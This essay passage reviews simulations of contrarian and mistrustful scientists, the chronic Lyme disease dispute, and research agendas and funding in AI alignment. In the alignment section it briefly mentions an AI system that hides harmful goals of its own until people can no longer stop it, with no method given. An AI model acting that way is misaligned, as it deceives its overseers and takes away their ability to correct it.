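In the 2015 simulations, the mavericks lost their lead in finding the peaks. In 200 steps, 100 mavericks still covered more of the significant ground than 100 followers, 37 percent compared with 23 percent, but the controls covered 67 percent. The mavericks also scored lower than in 2009, although Alexander and colleagues reported no error in the maverick rule. Part of the difference may come from the scientists' starting positions, because the 2015 simulations placed at least some of them in clusters.

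The swarm's results show that avoiding colleagues can work well, but not that it is necessary. With 100 scientists, the swarm was only one step faster than the controls, who ignore one another, and with ten it was slower. It explored more ground than any other group, but Alexander and colleagues warn that this comparison probably isn't meaningful, because the other groups stop at a peak while the swarm keeps moving.

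They also tested whether mavericks help followers by counting separately what each group explored. A hundred followers covered 23 percent of the significant ground on their own and 21 percent after 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks accounted for the whole improvement. Followers also seemed to get in the mavericks' way. Fifty mavericks covered 19 percent of the ground when there were 100 followers and 12 percent when there were 400, probably because followers use up the unvisited patches that mavericks look for.

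Alexander and colleagues point out that "division of cognitive labor" can mean that scientists work on different things or that they choose their work in different ways. The members of a swarm all follow the same rule but still spread out, as do Kitcher's prize-seekers, who all want the same prize. A field may therefore need some scientists to work on unusual things without needing them to choose their work in an unusual way.

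Other philosophers thought a better landscape model could still show the value of mixed communities. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) built one in which some scientists explore new approaches and others work near existing ones. The mixture helped as long as scientists weren't both too inflexible in choosing new topics and too ignorant of work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they were, the more it helped. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) found that having scientists who learn in different ways helped only when the problems were difficult enough.

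### When choices depend on one another

Two smooth hills make a very easy landscape, because any scientist who reaches a slope can climb to the top. Real approaches combine many choices, and the value of one often depends on the others. Here is an example with invented scores, based on the search for bacteria in the stomach:

| | Routine stain | Silver stain |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue from surgery | 5 | 4 |
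| Fresh biopsy | 4 | 9 |

A researcher who uses surgical tissue and the routine stain scores 5. If she changes only the stain or only the tissue, her score falls to 4, so she changes neither and never reaches the 9 that fresh biopsies and silver stain would give her. Copying may not help either. Suppose a colleague with fresh biopsies switches to silver stain and reports a five-point gain. If she switches stains too, her score falls by one.

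NK landscapes are models of such problems. N is the number of choices, each usually yes or no, and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. When K is 0, each choice can be improved separately. As K rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, with more peaks on which a researcher can get stuck.

Alexander and colleagues simulated researchers who try one change at a time and keep it if it helps. In some communities, whenever a change helped one researcher, all the others copied it. When similar combinations had unrelated scores, copying made almost no difference. With 96 choices and K at 8, the average score was 0.70 with copying and 0.68 without. In a smoother landscape of the same size, where similar combinations had similar scores, copying cut the average time needed from 995 steps to 253. Alexander and colleagues doubt that such models can show in general how scientists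 should learn from one another, because nobody knows in advance which landscape a real research problem resembles.

Researchers can also copy a colleague's whole approach. *Better than best* (Wu 2024) compares simulated communities in which everyone copies the best approach they know of with communities in which each researcher chooses at random among the approaches better than her own. The communities that choose at random can end up with better solutions. The simulations in Wu's 2023 dissertation, *Those Who Know Better*, include landscapes with 20 choices (about a million combinations) and K at 5 or 10.

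Suppose four researchers know one another's results, and their approaches score 10, 8, 6 and 5. No single change would improve the 10, but one would turn the 8 into a 14. If everyone copies the best approach, all four have the 10 after one round, and nobody still has the 8 to improve. If each researcher instead picks at random among the approaches better than their own, the one with the 6 takes up the 8 half the time and the one with the 5 does so a third of the time, so there is a two-thirds chance that at least one of them has it in the next round. The variety is temporary, like the transient diversity in Zollman's model.

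Wu's successful researchers agree with everyone else about which approach is best, and they always move to something better than what they have. They are not contrarians, but they don't all copy the best approach at once.

The same dissertation describes how a group of scientists can benefit from variety by keeping its results secret. In both NK landscapes and bandit models like Zollman's, a group that did this while others shared their results learned better and faster than the rest of the community. But a group did worst when others withheld results from it. If every group follows its own interest and keeps its results secret, they all do worse than if everyone shared.

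### Uncertain readings and trust

Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, treats landscape models and bandit models as versions of one problem. Landscape models usually have many options, and a single visit to an option gives its exact value. Bandit models usually have only two options, and each trial gives very little information about them. Huang's simulation combines many options with uncertain results.

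Nine researchers search a ring of 2,000 locations, each with a value between 1 and 100. Each researcher has three step sizes. Someone at location 100 with steps of 1, 6 and 3 first checks 101. If it seems worse, she stays and checks 106. If that seems better, she moves there and checks 109. When nobody can find anything better, the group gathers at the best location found and starts again.

The researchers see each value with a random error. If a trusted colleague has already visited a location, a researcher uses the colleague's reading. Otherwise she takes her own, and the group averages the two readings.

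Some measurement error can improve the results. On a fairly smooth landscape, a group divided into three subgroups that trusted only their own members did best when the standard deviation of the error was 8 points. With less error, they explored too little, and with more, the readings misled them too much. When everyone trusted everyone, error only made the results worse. Suppose a researcher at a location worth 62 considers one worth 60. She might read it as 58 and stay, while a colleague who measures it again might read it as 65, move there and find a higher hill beyond it.

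Distrust helped most when the researchers searched in similar ways. Huang compared nine researchers chosen at random with the nine who had done best alone. The best performers tended to use the same step sizes, so they often visited the same locations, and distrust made them check one another's readings. The random groups already explored widely and gained less. Huang cautions that the simulation has no limit on the number of searches and leaves out the drawbacks of distrust, such as poor communication. A distrustful researcher in the simulation also repeats a colleague's measurement, which is more useful than ignoring it.

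### Learning from people who seem successful

In Wu's model, researchers always know which approaches are better than their own. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated scientists who can only estimate which are better. They ran 2,301 simulations, in each of which 20 to 200 scientists together carried out 2,500 experiments. The simulated world has three to eight variables and contains some regular patterns surrounded by random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that she fits to her data.

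In each round, some scientists copy parts of a colleague's theory. Scientists whose theories seem to be doing badly are more likely to copy, and they tend to copy colleagues who seem to be doing well. The strength of this preference for successful colleagues varies between simulations. The scientists judge a theory by how well it fits data already collected, but Louis and Dubova can also test it on new data from the simulated world.

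The scientists overestimated how good their theories were, even in communities where nobody learned from anyone else. The gap between apparent and real success grew sharply as the world became more complicated. One reason is that the theories fitted noise in the data as if it were a pattern. The small number of experiments probably made this worse, since 2,500 experiments among 100 scientists gave each only 25, plus whatever colleagues shared.

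A stronger preference for copying apparently successful colleagues made the average theory look somewhat better but left its real quality almost unchanged, or slightly worse. Among the weakest quarter of theories, a strong preference lowered the median error from 168 percent to 114 percent, but among the best quarter it raised the median error from 68 percent to 88 percent. Scientists who copied the apparent leaders also made much more similar predictions, so they explored fewer alternatives.

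Louis and Dubova then used a computer search to find the habits that would make theories look as successful as possible. In all six environments they tried, these habits were strongly preferring apparent success and using the most complicated theories available, and they made the theories' real performance worse.

Whether a field should accept this trade depends on what it does with its theories. If doctors each treat patients according to their own theory, improving the worst theories may matter most. If a field needs one excellent theory that everyone can later adopt, protecting the best ones matters more. But the simulated scientists can't see which theory is best, so a varied community might have an excellent theory without recognizing it.

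### Avoiding a crowd or rejecting its judgment

People may call a researcher a contrarian because she works where few others do, or because she thinks most of her colleagues are wrong. Simulated mavericks are contrarians only in the first way. They accept all their colleagues' reports and use them to find unexplored ground. They aren't stubborn either, since they turn back as soon as a new patch is worse than the last. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) notes that models of this kind assume scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of every explored approach. The success of simulated mavericks is therefore no reason to reject a field's opinion of an approach the field has already tried.

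To avoid a crowd, a researcher mainly needs to know what others are working on. She can agree with them about everything. Her reason for choosing an approach weakens if many people join her. Her main difficulty is that an approach may look unexplored because people tried it, failed and never published. The simulated scientists in Weisberg and Muldoon's model don't have this problem because they leave a mark on every patch they visit.

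A researcher who thinks her colleagues are wrong often has to return to ground they have already covered. After Palmer's study of stomach tissue, a maverick would have looked elsewhere, but Warren found the bacteria in the same kind of tissue. Alexander and colleagues make a similar point about the model, that if scientists sometimes misjudge a patch, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time because an earlier visitor reported that it was worthless.

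She also needs a reason to think the earlier work was mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives an approach a 20 percent chance of being good, that a test misses a good approach 30 percent of the time, and that a bad approach always fails. After one failed test, the chance that the approach is good falls to about 7 percent, and after three independent failures it is less than 1 percent. But if all three teams used the same unsuitable stain, she learns almost nothing from the second and third failures. The chance is then still about 7 percent, which may be enough to justify a cheap test with a different stain.

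Louis and Dubova's results give a researcher some reason to doubt that a popular theory is as good as it looks. But the scientists in their model also overestimated their own theories, including in communities where nobody copied anyone, so she has the same reason to doubt her own theory.

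## Chronic Lyme disease: when neither side gives way

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by tick bites. A short course of antibiotics cures most people, but some stay ill for months or years. Since the early 1990s, doctors have disagreed about what is wrong with these patients and whether more antibiotics would help. The two sides have mostly grown more distrustful of each other, whereas those in the Flores dispute answered each other with new measurements.

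### Two questions about one illness

The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified Lyme disease in the mid-1970s, after hundreds of people around Lyme, Connecticut, developed joint pain, exhaustion and trouble thinking. Willy Burgdorfer, a medical entomologist, later isolated the spiral bacterium that causes it, *Borrelia burgdorferi*. By the early 1990s Steere worried that doctors were diagnosing Lyme in anyone with similar symptoms they couldn't otherwise explain, and that some patients were taking harmful courses of antibiotics they didn't need. He published a warning in 1993. By the end of the decade, angry patients were sending him death threats.

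O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, separate two questions in the dispute, whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses make patients better. So-called Lyme-literate doctors answer yes to both, and some give intravenous antibiotics for long periods. Most physicians, including Steere, think these patients have either lasting damage from a past infection or another poorly understood illness, such as fibromyalgia or chronic fatigue syndrome.

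The minority has some evidence on the first question. Experimenters found that macaques could still test positive after intense antibiotic treatment, and that some treated animals could pass the bacterium back to ticks. *Chronic Lyme Disease May Be Associated with Persistent Infection*, a press release from Union Square Medical Associates, describes a review of 56 studies by two clinicians and the head of a patient group, who counted 35 in which the bacterium survived treatment. The release doesn't include the results of the other 21. Even if the reviewers are right, long treatment might not work, because bacteria that survive one course of a drug may survive a longer one. Raphael Stricker, one of the reviewers, called for better drugs.

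In 2001, Mark Klempner and colleagues tested long treatment by giving 129 patients either 30 days of intravenous antibiotics followed by 60 days of pills, or matching placebos. More than a third of the patients on antibiotics improved, and about as many improved on placebo. In a smaller American trial in 2003, however, a month of intravenous antibiotics reduced fatigue but didn't help with thinking. In a Dutch trial of 280 patients, published in 2016, twelve extra weeks of antibiotics after an initial two weeks brought no further benefit.

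In 2020 the American professional societies for infectious diseases, neurology and rheumatology jointly advised against more antibiotics for patients who have lasting fatigue, pain or cognitive trouble but no objective sign of infection. The International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society, to which many Lyme-literate doctors belong, had advised doctors in 2014 to discuss further antibiotics with such patients.

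Patients lose something whichever side they turn to. In *The wrong cure*, an opinion piece published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, physician Jake Scott describes patients who come to him with a diagnosis of chronic Lyme disease. They have often spent years seeing six or eight doctors, and he thinks most of them never had Lyme disease. A typical patient tested positive only for IgM, an antibody the body makes in the first weeks of an infection. Years into an illness, a positive IgM test without IgG, the longer-lasting antibody, is a well-known false positive. If Scott is right, these patients risk taking useless drugs for months while nobody looks for the real cause of their illness. Scott also objects to a new federal plan on Lyme disease, which he thinks gives official support to a diagnosis that is often wrong.

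Other patients have trouble persuading anyone that they are ill. In *After the antibiotics* (2026), a post on the neuroscience blog PennNeuroKnow, Stephen Wisser describes a controversy over whether the neurological symptoms some patients still have after treatment are real or "all in their head". And if the Lyme-literate doctors are right, most physicians are withholding a treatment that works.

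### How honest scientists can split for good

O'Connor and Weatherall were puzzled that the dispute had lasted, because both groups of doctors read the same articles and seem to want to help patients. But most physicians regard the Lyme-literate doctors as quacks, and the Lyme-literate doctors suspect that industry has influenced Steere and his collaborators.

O'Connor and Weatherall studied the effects of such mistrust by adding it to Zollman's 2007 simulation, in which scientists test a new treatment only if their credence that it beats the old one is at least 0.5. The scientists all see every result, but they doubt results from colleagues whose credences are far from their own.

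Let d be the difference between two scientists' credences, and m the strength of mistrust. When a colleague reports a result E, the listener gives the following probability that it really happened:

1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how probable she thought the result was before he reported it. If the two agree completely, d is 0 and she is certain that the report is accurate. If d·m is 1 or more, the formula gives P(E), so his report has told her nothing. She then averages the credence she would have if the result were real and the credence she would have if it weren't, weighted by how probable she finds each. While d·m is below 1, this simplifies to:

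new credence = old credence + (1 − d·m) × (credence with full trust − old credence)

Suppose m is 2 and the new treatment works for either 60 or 40 percent of patients. Iris begins with a credence of 0.6 that it is the better treatment, Jon with 0.3 and Kay with 0.2. (Iris and Jon come from an example by O'Connor and Weatherall.) Only Iris tests it, and she cures seven of ten patients in each of two trials.

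| | Start | After Iris's first result | After her second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Jon | 0.30 | 0.45 | just over 0.50 |
| Kay | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With full trust, Kay's credence would have reached 0.56 after the first result. Instead it moves to 0.27 while Iris's moves to 0.88. They are now 0.61 apart, so d·m is more than 1 and Kay ignores everything Iris finds from then on. Jon's credence gets just high enough for him to try the treatment himself. Kay still listens to Jon, and if he also cures seven of ten, her credence rises to 0.48.

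A community is permanently split once some members have credences above 0.99 and everyone else prefers the old treatment and is too far from the believers to listen to them. This can happen only if m is greater than 1. At m = 1.1, only scientists with credences below about 0.08 are too far from the believers to listen. The limit rises to about 0.32 at m = 1.5 and about 0.49 at m = 2, where nearly everyone who prefers the old treatment falls below it. When m is exactly 1, the community always agrees eventually, but takes two or three times as long as it would without mistrust.

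O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists with values of m from 0 to 3, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. Overall, 40 percent of runs ended in agreement on the better treatment, 10 percent in agreement on the worse one and 50 percent in a permanent split. They warn against taking these percentages seriously, because the results depend on the settings and a single holdout is enough for a run to count as a split. The more reliable finding is that stronger mistrust leaves more scientists with false beliefs. The results were worse still when scientists treated a report from a colleague with very different beliefs as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

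But the model fits the Lyme dispute less well than it seems to. O'Connor and Weatherall simulate only cases in which the new treatment is better. If it were worse, a split couldn't last. The believers would keep testing it, and because scientists in the model always trust their own results, they would give it up after enough failures. So if long courses of antibiotics don't work, mistrust alone can't explain why some doctors have prescribed them for decades. Those doctors must also be misreading their own results, which is easy to do without a placebo group. A doctor who saw only the patients on antibiotics in Klempner's trials would have seen more than a third of them improve.

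O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers, perhaps through the National Science Foundation, to review the evidence on Lyme disease. Such a group could do for the two sides what Jon does for Kay in the model. It would have to be close enough to both sides for both to listen to it, which may be hard to arrange after thirty years.

### How much bias a group can use

Scientists can also discount evidence because of what it shows, which is a kind of confirmation bias. Gabriel and O'Connor simulate this bias in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, using Zollman's 2010 model, in which scientists keep a tally of successes and failures for each method. One method works 50 percent of the time and the other 49.9 percent, and each test has 1,000 trials. They also draw on a longer study they published in 2024.

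When a colleague reports a result, a scientist calculates λ, the probability of exactly that result under her current beliefs. She accepts the report with probability λ^t, where t is the strength of her bias, and otherwise ignores it. If λ is 0.1, she accepts it 56 percent of the time when t is 0.25 and 32 percent of the time when t is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, with groups of 3 to 11 scientists. The stronger the bias, up to the highest value they tried, 0.75, the more often the group agreed on the better method. Scientists who preferred the better method were slower to abandon it after unlucky results, so the group tested both methods for longer. It also took longer to agree. Without bias, every group had reached agreement within 10,000 rounds. With a bias of 0.75, almost 5 percent of groups may still not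 have agreed after 30,000.

The bias in this model partly consists of ignoring most reports, whether or not they fit a scientist's beliefs, because any exact result out of 1,000 trials is improbable. For example, with t at 0.5, a scientist with a very large tally behind her estimate of 50 percent accepts a report of exactly 500 successes, the best match for her beliefs, only about 16 percent of the time. She accepts a report of 478 about 10 percent of the time. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from the same source as in Zollman's ring, where scientists hear from fewer colleagues. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which a scientist considers only which method a result favors. Bias helped there too, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on scientists ignoring most reports.

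Bias does harm in the version where a scientist ignores every result she considers less likely than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and she is firmly convinced that the better method works only 45 percent of the time. She then accepts only reports of between 429 and 471 successes. The method really works half the time, so she rejects about 96 percent of her colleagues' results, and the few she accepts come from unlucky experiments that reinforce her mistake. Under the milder rule with t at 0.5, she would accept about one in 80 reports of 500 successes, which would be enough to correct her over thousands of rounds.

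Gabriel and O'Connor found that stricter thresholds led more groups to split permanently and left fewer scientists with true beliefs, although a low threshold sometimes helped slightly. They add that even mild bias does little good when one method is clearly better, because nearly every group then succeeds without it.

### Dissenters whom no result can move

Zollman's stubborn scientists respond to every result, even if one of them would need to see two million patients before changing his mind. *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, simulates an agent who never responds to evidence. This agent tests only the worse method, and its results look better than they should. The other agents are honest and learn from everything they see. A single biased agent is enough to stop the community from ever settling on the truth.

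Holman and Bruner meant their model to capture problems in medical research, where a company may have a product to defend. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which tobacco companies set up in 1954. It claimed to investigate the health effects of smoking but selectively shared misleading results. Holman and Bruner pointed out in later work that when scientists use different methods, industry can fund those whose methods happen to favor its products, without distorting anyone's results.

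In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the community does much better if scientists can learn whom to trust. Each scientist uses a statistical test to check a colleague's results against her own beliefs, and gives that colleague less weight if the results look too improbable. Mistrust does only harm in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, but all the scientists there are honest, so there is nobody they ought to mistrust, and they judge colleagues by their opinions rather than their data. Judging by data can also go wrong, because a scientist whom the biased agent has already influenced will find the biased data plausible.

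O'Connor and Weatherall suggest another rule, which is to doubt sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's. This would catch the tobacco committee, but it would also catch a lone discoverer until somebody repeated her work. Warren and Marshall would have failed it until Skirrow's laboratory reproduced their findings.

A dissenter who is slow to revise her views can look the same for years as one who never revises them. Asking a dissenter in advance what result would change her mind helps tell the two apart. Someone like Kay could name such a result, even if she now ignores the people most likely to produce it.

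### Variety that a field can end

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) compare modelers' proposals for maintaining diversity in science. They judge each by how much it helps, what harm it does and whether it is feasible. Another useful question is whether a field could end the diversity once the evidence is in.

| What keeps variety going | How a field could end it |
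|---|---|
| Grants for unpopular work | Stop renewing them |
| Teams that work in isolation | Let them compare results |
| Companies that keep results secret | Require publication after a set period |
| Stubbornness and confirmation bias | No direct way |
| Distrust between groups | No direct way |

Wu and O'Connor favor the grants. A funding agency could give most of its money to the most promising theories and smaller amounts to others, with more for exploration where accuracy matters more than speed. Where experts disagree about what is promising, it could hold a lottery that gives the more popular proposals better odds. The scientists who take on the unlikely projects can then believe whatever the evidence supports. Wu and O'Connor think the agency may owe these scientists extra compensation, because they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. Wu and O'Connor also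 recommend long-term grants in fields where laboratories can't easily change their equipment. Long grants make it harder to stop funding a variety of projects, so their length should probably match the time a fair test needs.

They oppose reducing communication in general, which would slow every field down and help only a few, but they approve of isolating teams for a limited time. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, for example, four teams each developed their own method for producing an image of a black hole and compared their images only at the end. Working apart made one team's mistake less likely to spread to the others, so the teams could be more confident in the images when they turned out to be similar.

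In a simulation by Wu, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalized group, which still listens to everybody. The marginalized scientists learn more than they otherwise would, because the dominant group spends longer testing poor methods. Wu and O'Connor reject ignoring a group as a source of variety, since it is unjust and can leave the dominant group permanently wrong. They suggest instead that a field should promote the work of people it has tended to ignore.

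Stubbornness and confirmation bias are less unjust, but Wu and O'Connor doubt that anyone should encourage them. These traits are hard to change and don't weaken just because a question has been answered. Wu and O'Connor use the Lyme dispute to show how much harm a lasting split can do.

Medical researchers must also respect equipoise, the principle that doctors may enroll patients in a trial only when they are uncertain which treatment is better. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when a field is divided, funders can pay different researchers to test the treatments they each prefer. In the Lyme dispute this would achieve little unless both groups used the same placebo comparison, since each already has its own evidence and distrusts the other's. Wu and O'Connor add that it may be wrong to test a treatment at all when hardly anyone believes in it.

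### Signs that dissent has outlived its use

In 1979 an outsider couldn't have known whether Warren was right about bacteria or was making the same kind of mistake as Rosenow, who blamed the wrong ones for years. After a decade or two of dispute, an observer who can't judge the science can at least look at how the dissenters work.

It is a bad sign when dissenters stop proposing tests that could go against them. Researchers who looked for live bacteria in macaques treated with antibiotics ran a real test, because they could have found none. A doctor who reports, without a placebo group, that many of her patients felt better on antibiotics has not run such a test.

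Failed predictions are more serious. If long courses of antibiotics cure a lingering infection, patients who take them should do better than patients on placebo, and in the two larger trials they didn't. One failure needn't end a line of research, but the dissenters' explanation for it should lead to another test, just as blaming Palmer's result on his stain could have led to one.

*Secretary Kennedy Is On Tour Announcing New Actions for Lyme Disease*, a newsletter post by a clinician who claims to have heard the stories of more than 13,000 patients, reports that many of them relapsed when they stopped taking antibiotics. The post blames hardy forms of the bacterium and recommends a drug called dapsone, which researchers could compare with a placebo. But it also blames other infections, mold, hormones, sleep and a long list of other problems, and objects to trials that admit only "pure Lyme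 disease cases". Some patients may well have several illnesses, but with so many possible causes, there is always another explanation when a patient fails to recover.

Ignoring rivals' evidence can count against either side. A physician who dismisses the macaque experiments because Lyme-literate doctors cite them makes the same mistake as a Lyme-literate doctor who dismisses Klempner's trials because he distrusts insurance companies. An observer doesn't need to decide who is right to check whether each side addresses the other's best results in its papers.

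These signs can also mislead, since a theory may produce no new tests simply because nobody is working on it. In 1955, most of them would have suggested that the bacterial theory of ulcers was finished. So it helps to ask what a decisive test would require and whether anyone has done it properly. Researchers have already run several placebo-controlled trials of long courses of antibiotics.

Researchers know much less about why some treated patients stay ill. Afshar (2026), in *Lyme disease may have hidden health impact even after treatment*, reports that a Tufts University team infected mice with the Lyme bacterium and found lasting changes in the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off in bone marrow cells. These changes could persist after treatment. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in people. Tanja Petnicki-Ocwieja, the study's senior author, suggests looking for similar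 changes in patients with persistent symptoms and in patients who recovered fully. Doctors on both sides of the dispute could refer patients to such a study.

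## Contrarian agendas in AI alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people actually want, often can't run the experiment they most need, whereas doctors who disagree about long courses of antibiotics can run a placebo trial. Many alignment researchers worry mainly about systems far more capable than today's, and a method that works on a current chatbot may not work on those. They also disagree about how much time they have to find out.

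In AI alignment, an agenda is a research program built around one idea for making AI safe. A contrarian agenda is one that most of the field thinks is unpromising or mistaken. Two organizations have tried to get more unusual agendas started, one by training new researchers and the other by testing overlooked ideas.

### Who works on what, and who pays

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links by agenda. It estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behavior by optimizing its output, mostly at the companies that build the models. It lists 57 outputs on attacking current models to see what they do, 44 on sparse coding, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, and only 10 on agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency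 and optimization mathematically. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly catch work that is easy to write a paper about, so they probably missed some of the strangest ideas.

Safety papers at AI conferences are also concentrated in a few topics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers.

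Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, even though its theorists published about as much as before. They wrote about six of the roughly 34 safety papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, by which time the yearly total had grown nearly fortyfold.

Philanthropists pay for much of the work outside the companies. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these estimates for four of them, which cover AI safety broadly and not just technical research:

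| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Coefficient gave about 80 percent of the four funders' total in 2025 and would give about 60 percent in 2026. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another. Coefficient also advises other major philanthropists, and Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient appointed a managing director to expand this work.

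Several funders often support the same organization. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research institute's 2025 funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million that year, 86 percent of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

It is harder to find out which agendas the money supports. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated fact-checking site, cites an analysis that found 68 percent of $28 million in Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical safety grants went to evaluations and benchmarks. But in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its commitments that year to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. The 68 percent may therefore describe only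 a small part of its giving.

A dominant funder can still pay for several approaches at once. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new initiatives. But if it misjudges an agenda, few others have the money to correct the mistake. It may also be slow to notice new agendas. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and researchers' attention rarely arrive together and often arrive years apart.

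### Disagreement about the problem itself

The chemists in Kitcher's model all want to know the structure of the same molecule. Alignment researchers don't all want the same thing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment":

- **Task reliability:** the system does what its developers and users want it to do.
- **Social judiciousness:** the system doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as discrimination or misinformation.
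- **Takeover avoidance:** the system doesn't pursue harmful goals of its own, which it might hide until people can no longer stop it.

Progress on one alignment ideal can set back another. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a method that stops a model from making things up, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes the model more competent, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad. Jha and colleagues therefore say that the three ideals compete and that researchers should state which one they are working toward.

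Silva objects to how the field defines safety. AI companies, government safety institutes and research nonprofits largely decide which risks count as safety, and their definitions center on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted, eight mention race and none makes it central. Silva deliberately adopted the companies' narrow definition and counted papers on discrimination as ethics, so the low number partly reflects how the study sorted papers. It still shows that someone who thinks racial harm is a safety problem has few colleagues in this literature. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rejects the whole project of alignment, and its ethics statement calls for scrutiny of the opportunities lost by pursuing particular technical approaches.

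Researchers who agree that takeover is the main danger still disagree about basic questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 how they expected things to go. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven broadly accepted the usual story of takeover by a misaligned system, and two explicitly rejected it. The sample wasn't representative, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early organization that several interviewees criticized.

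Two of the seven who expected scaled-up language models added that the field should concentrate on them regardless of how likely they were, because researchers can study them now.

More experiments may not end these disputes. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a range of opinion on whether tests of today's systems are evidence about much more capable ones. Researchers at one extreme think a method that aligns weaker systems will also align stronger ones, so alignment is an ordinary science. Those at the other think success on weaker systems is no evidence at all. One researcher may therefore conclude from a successful experiment that the problem is nearly solved, while another learns nothing from it.

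In Zollman's simulations, having a variety of methods helps because everyone eventually learns from the results which method is better. If alignment researchers don't agree on which results count, a contrarian agenda may go on indefinitely or lose its funding for no good reason.

*Disagreements about Alignment* suggests looking for agreement on the narrower question of whether an agenda would help if it succeeded. Researchers can sometimes test an agenda's assumptions without a powerful AI. For example, ambitious value learning is an attempt to infer people's values from their behavior. Stuart Armstrong argued that any behavior is consistent with any values unless one adds assumptions about how people reason. Such an argument can weaken the case for an agenda or show its supporters what they need to add.

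### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

In 2022 Conjecture, a London AI company, ran a program called Refine to produce researchers with their own agendas. Its organizer, Adam Shimi, gave his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach seemed to him a full solution, and he thought that many important discoveries come from combining partial evidence from different angles.

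Shimi saw three obstacles to more varied approaches to alignment. Newcomers learned the field from established researchers, and so learned to see the problem as those researchers did. Many also believed they first had to master mathematics, philosophy, machine learning or the whole literature. People who worked alone got almost no feedback.

Shimi modeled Refine on startup incubators. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for it, and the participants received a stipend, travel and housing for three months. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed ideas and discussed with Shimi the assumptions behind each idea, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If nobody could see how to improve an idea, the participant wrote it up and started another.

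Shimi acted as a general mentor so that participants wouldn't inherit a specialist's agenda. Five established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the work at the end.

The first cohort, from August to October 2022, had five members: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two had been deeply involved with the field, two had thought about it a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

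In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi counted no successes among the program's five participants. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had turned to building up the field, and one wanted to learn more first. The participants had written about 25 posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and all of them said they would highly recommend the program.

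Shimi blamed the way he had run it. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and for the overlapping rationalist community. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and no linguist or sociologist was likely to apply. He thought he should have tried harder to select people who could tolerate the difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas and change their minds. He also wished he had started with an overview of existing work and exercises in finding its flaws.

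The last point conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the program. Refine kept specialists at a distance so that participants would see the problem afresh, but Shimi concluded that they needed to understand it in detail before they could produce useful ideas. Newcomers who learn the field's existing views thoroughly are more likely to adopt them. A program for new agendas probably has to accept some of this risk, because an original idea isn't much use if it doesn't address a known difficulty.

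Zero out of five is also weak evidence. If each participant had a 20 percent chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time. Shimi was judging them only a few weeks after the program ended. In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a small organization for agent foundations, and Gietelink Oldenziel helped found Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. It is unclear how much Refine contributed to either, but the early result could not show what its participants would go on to do.

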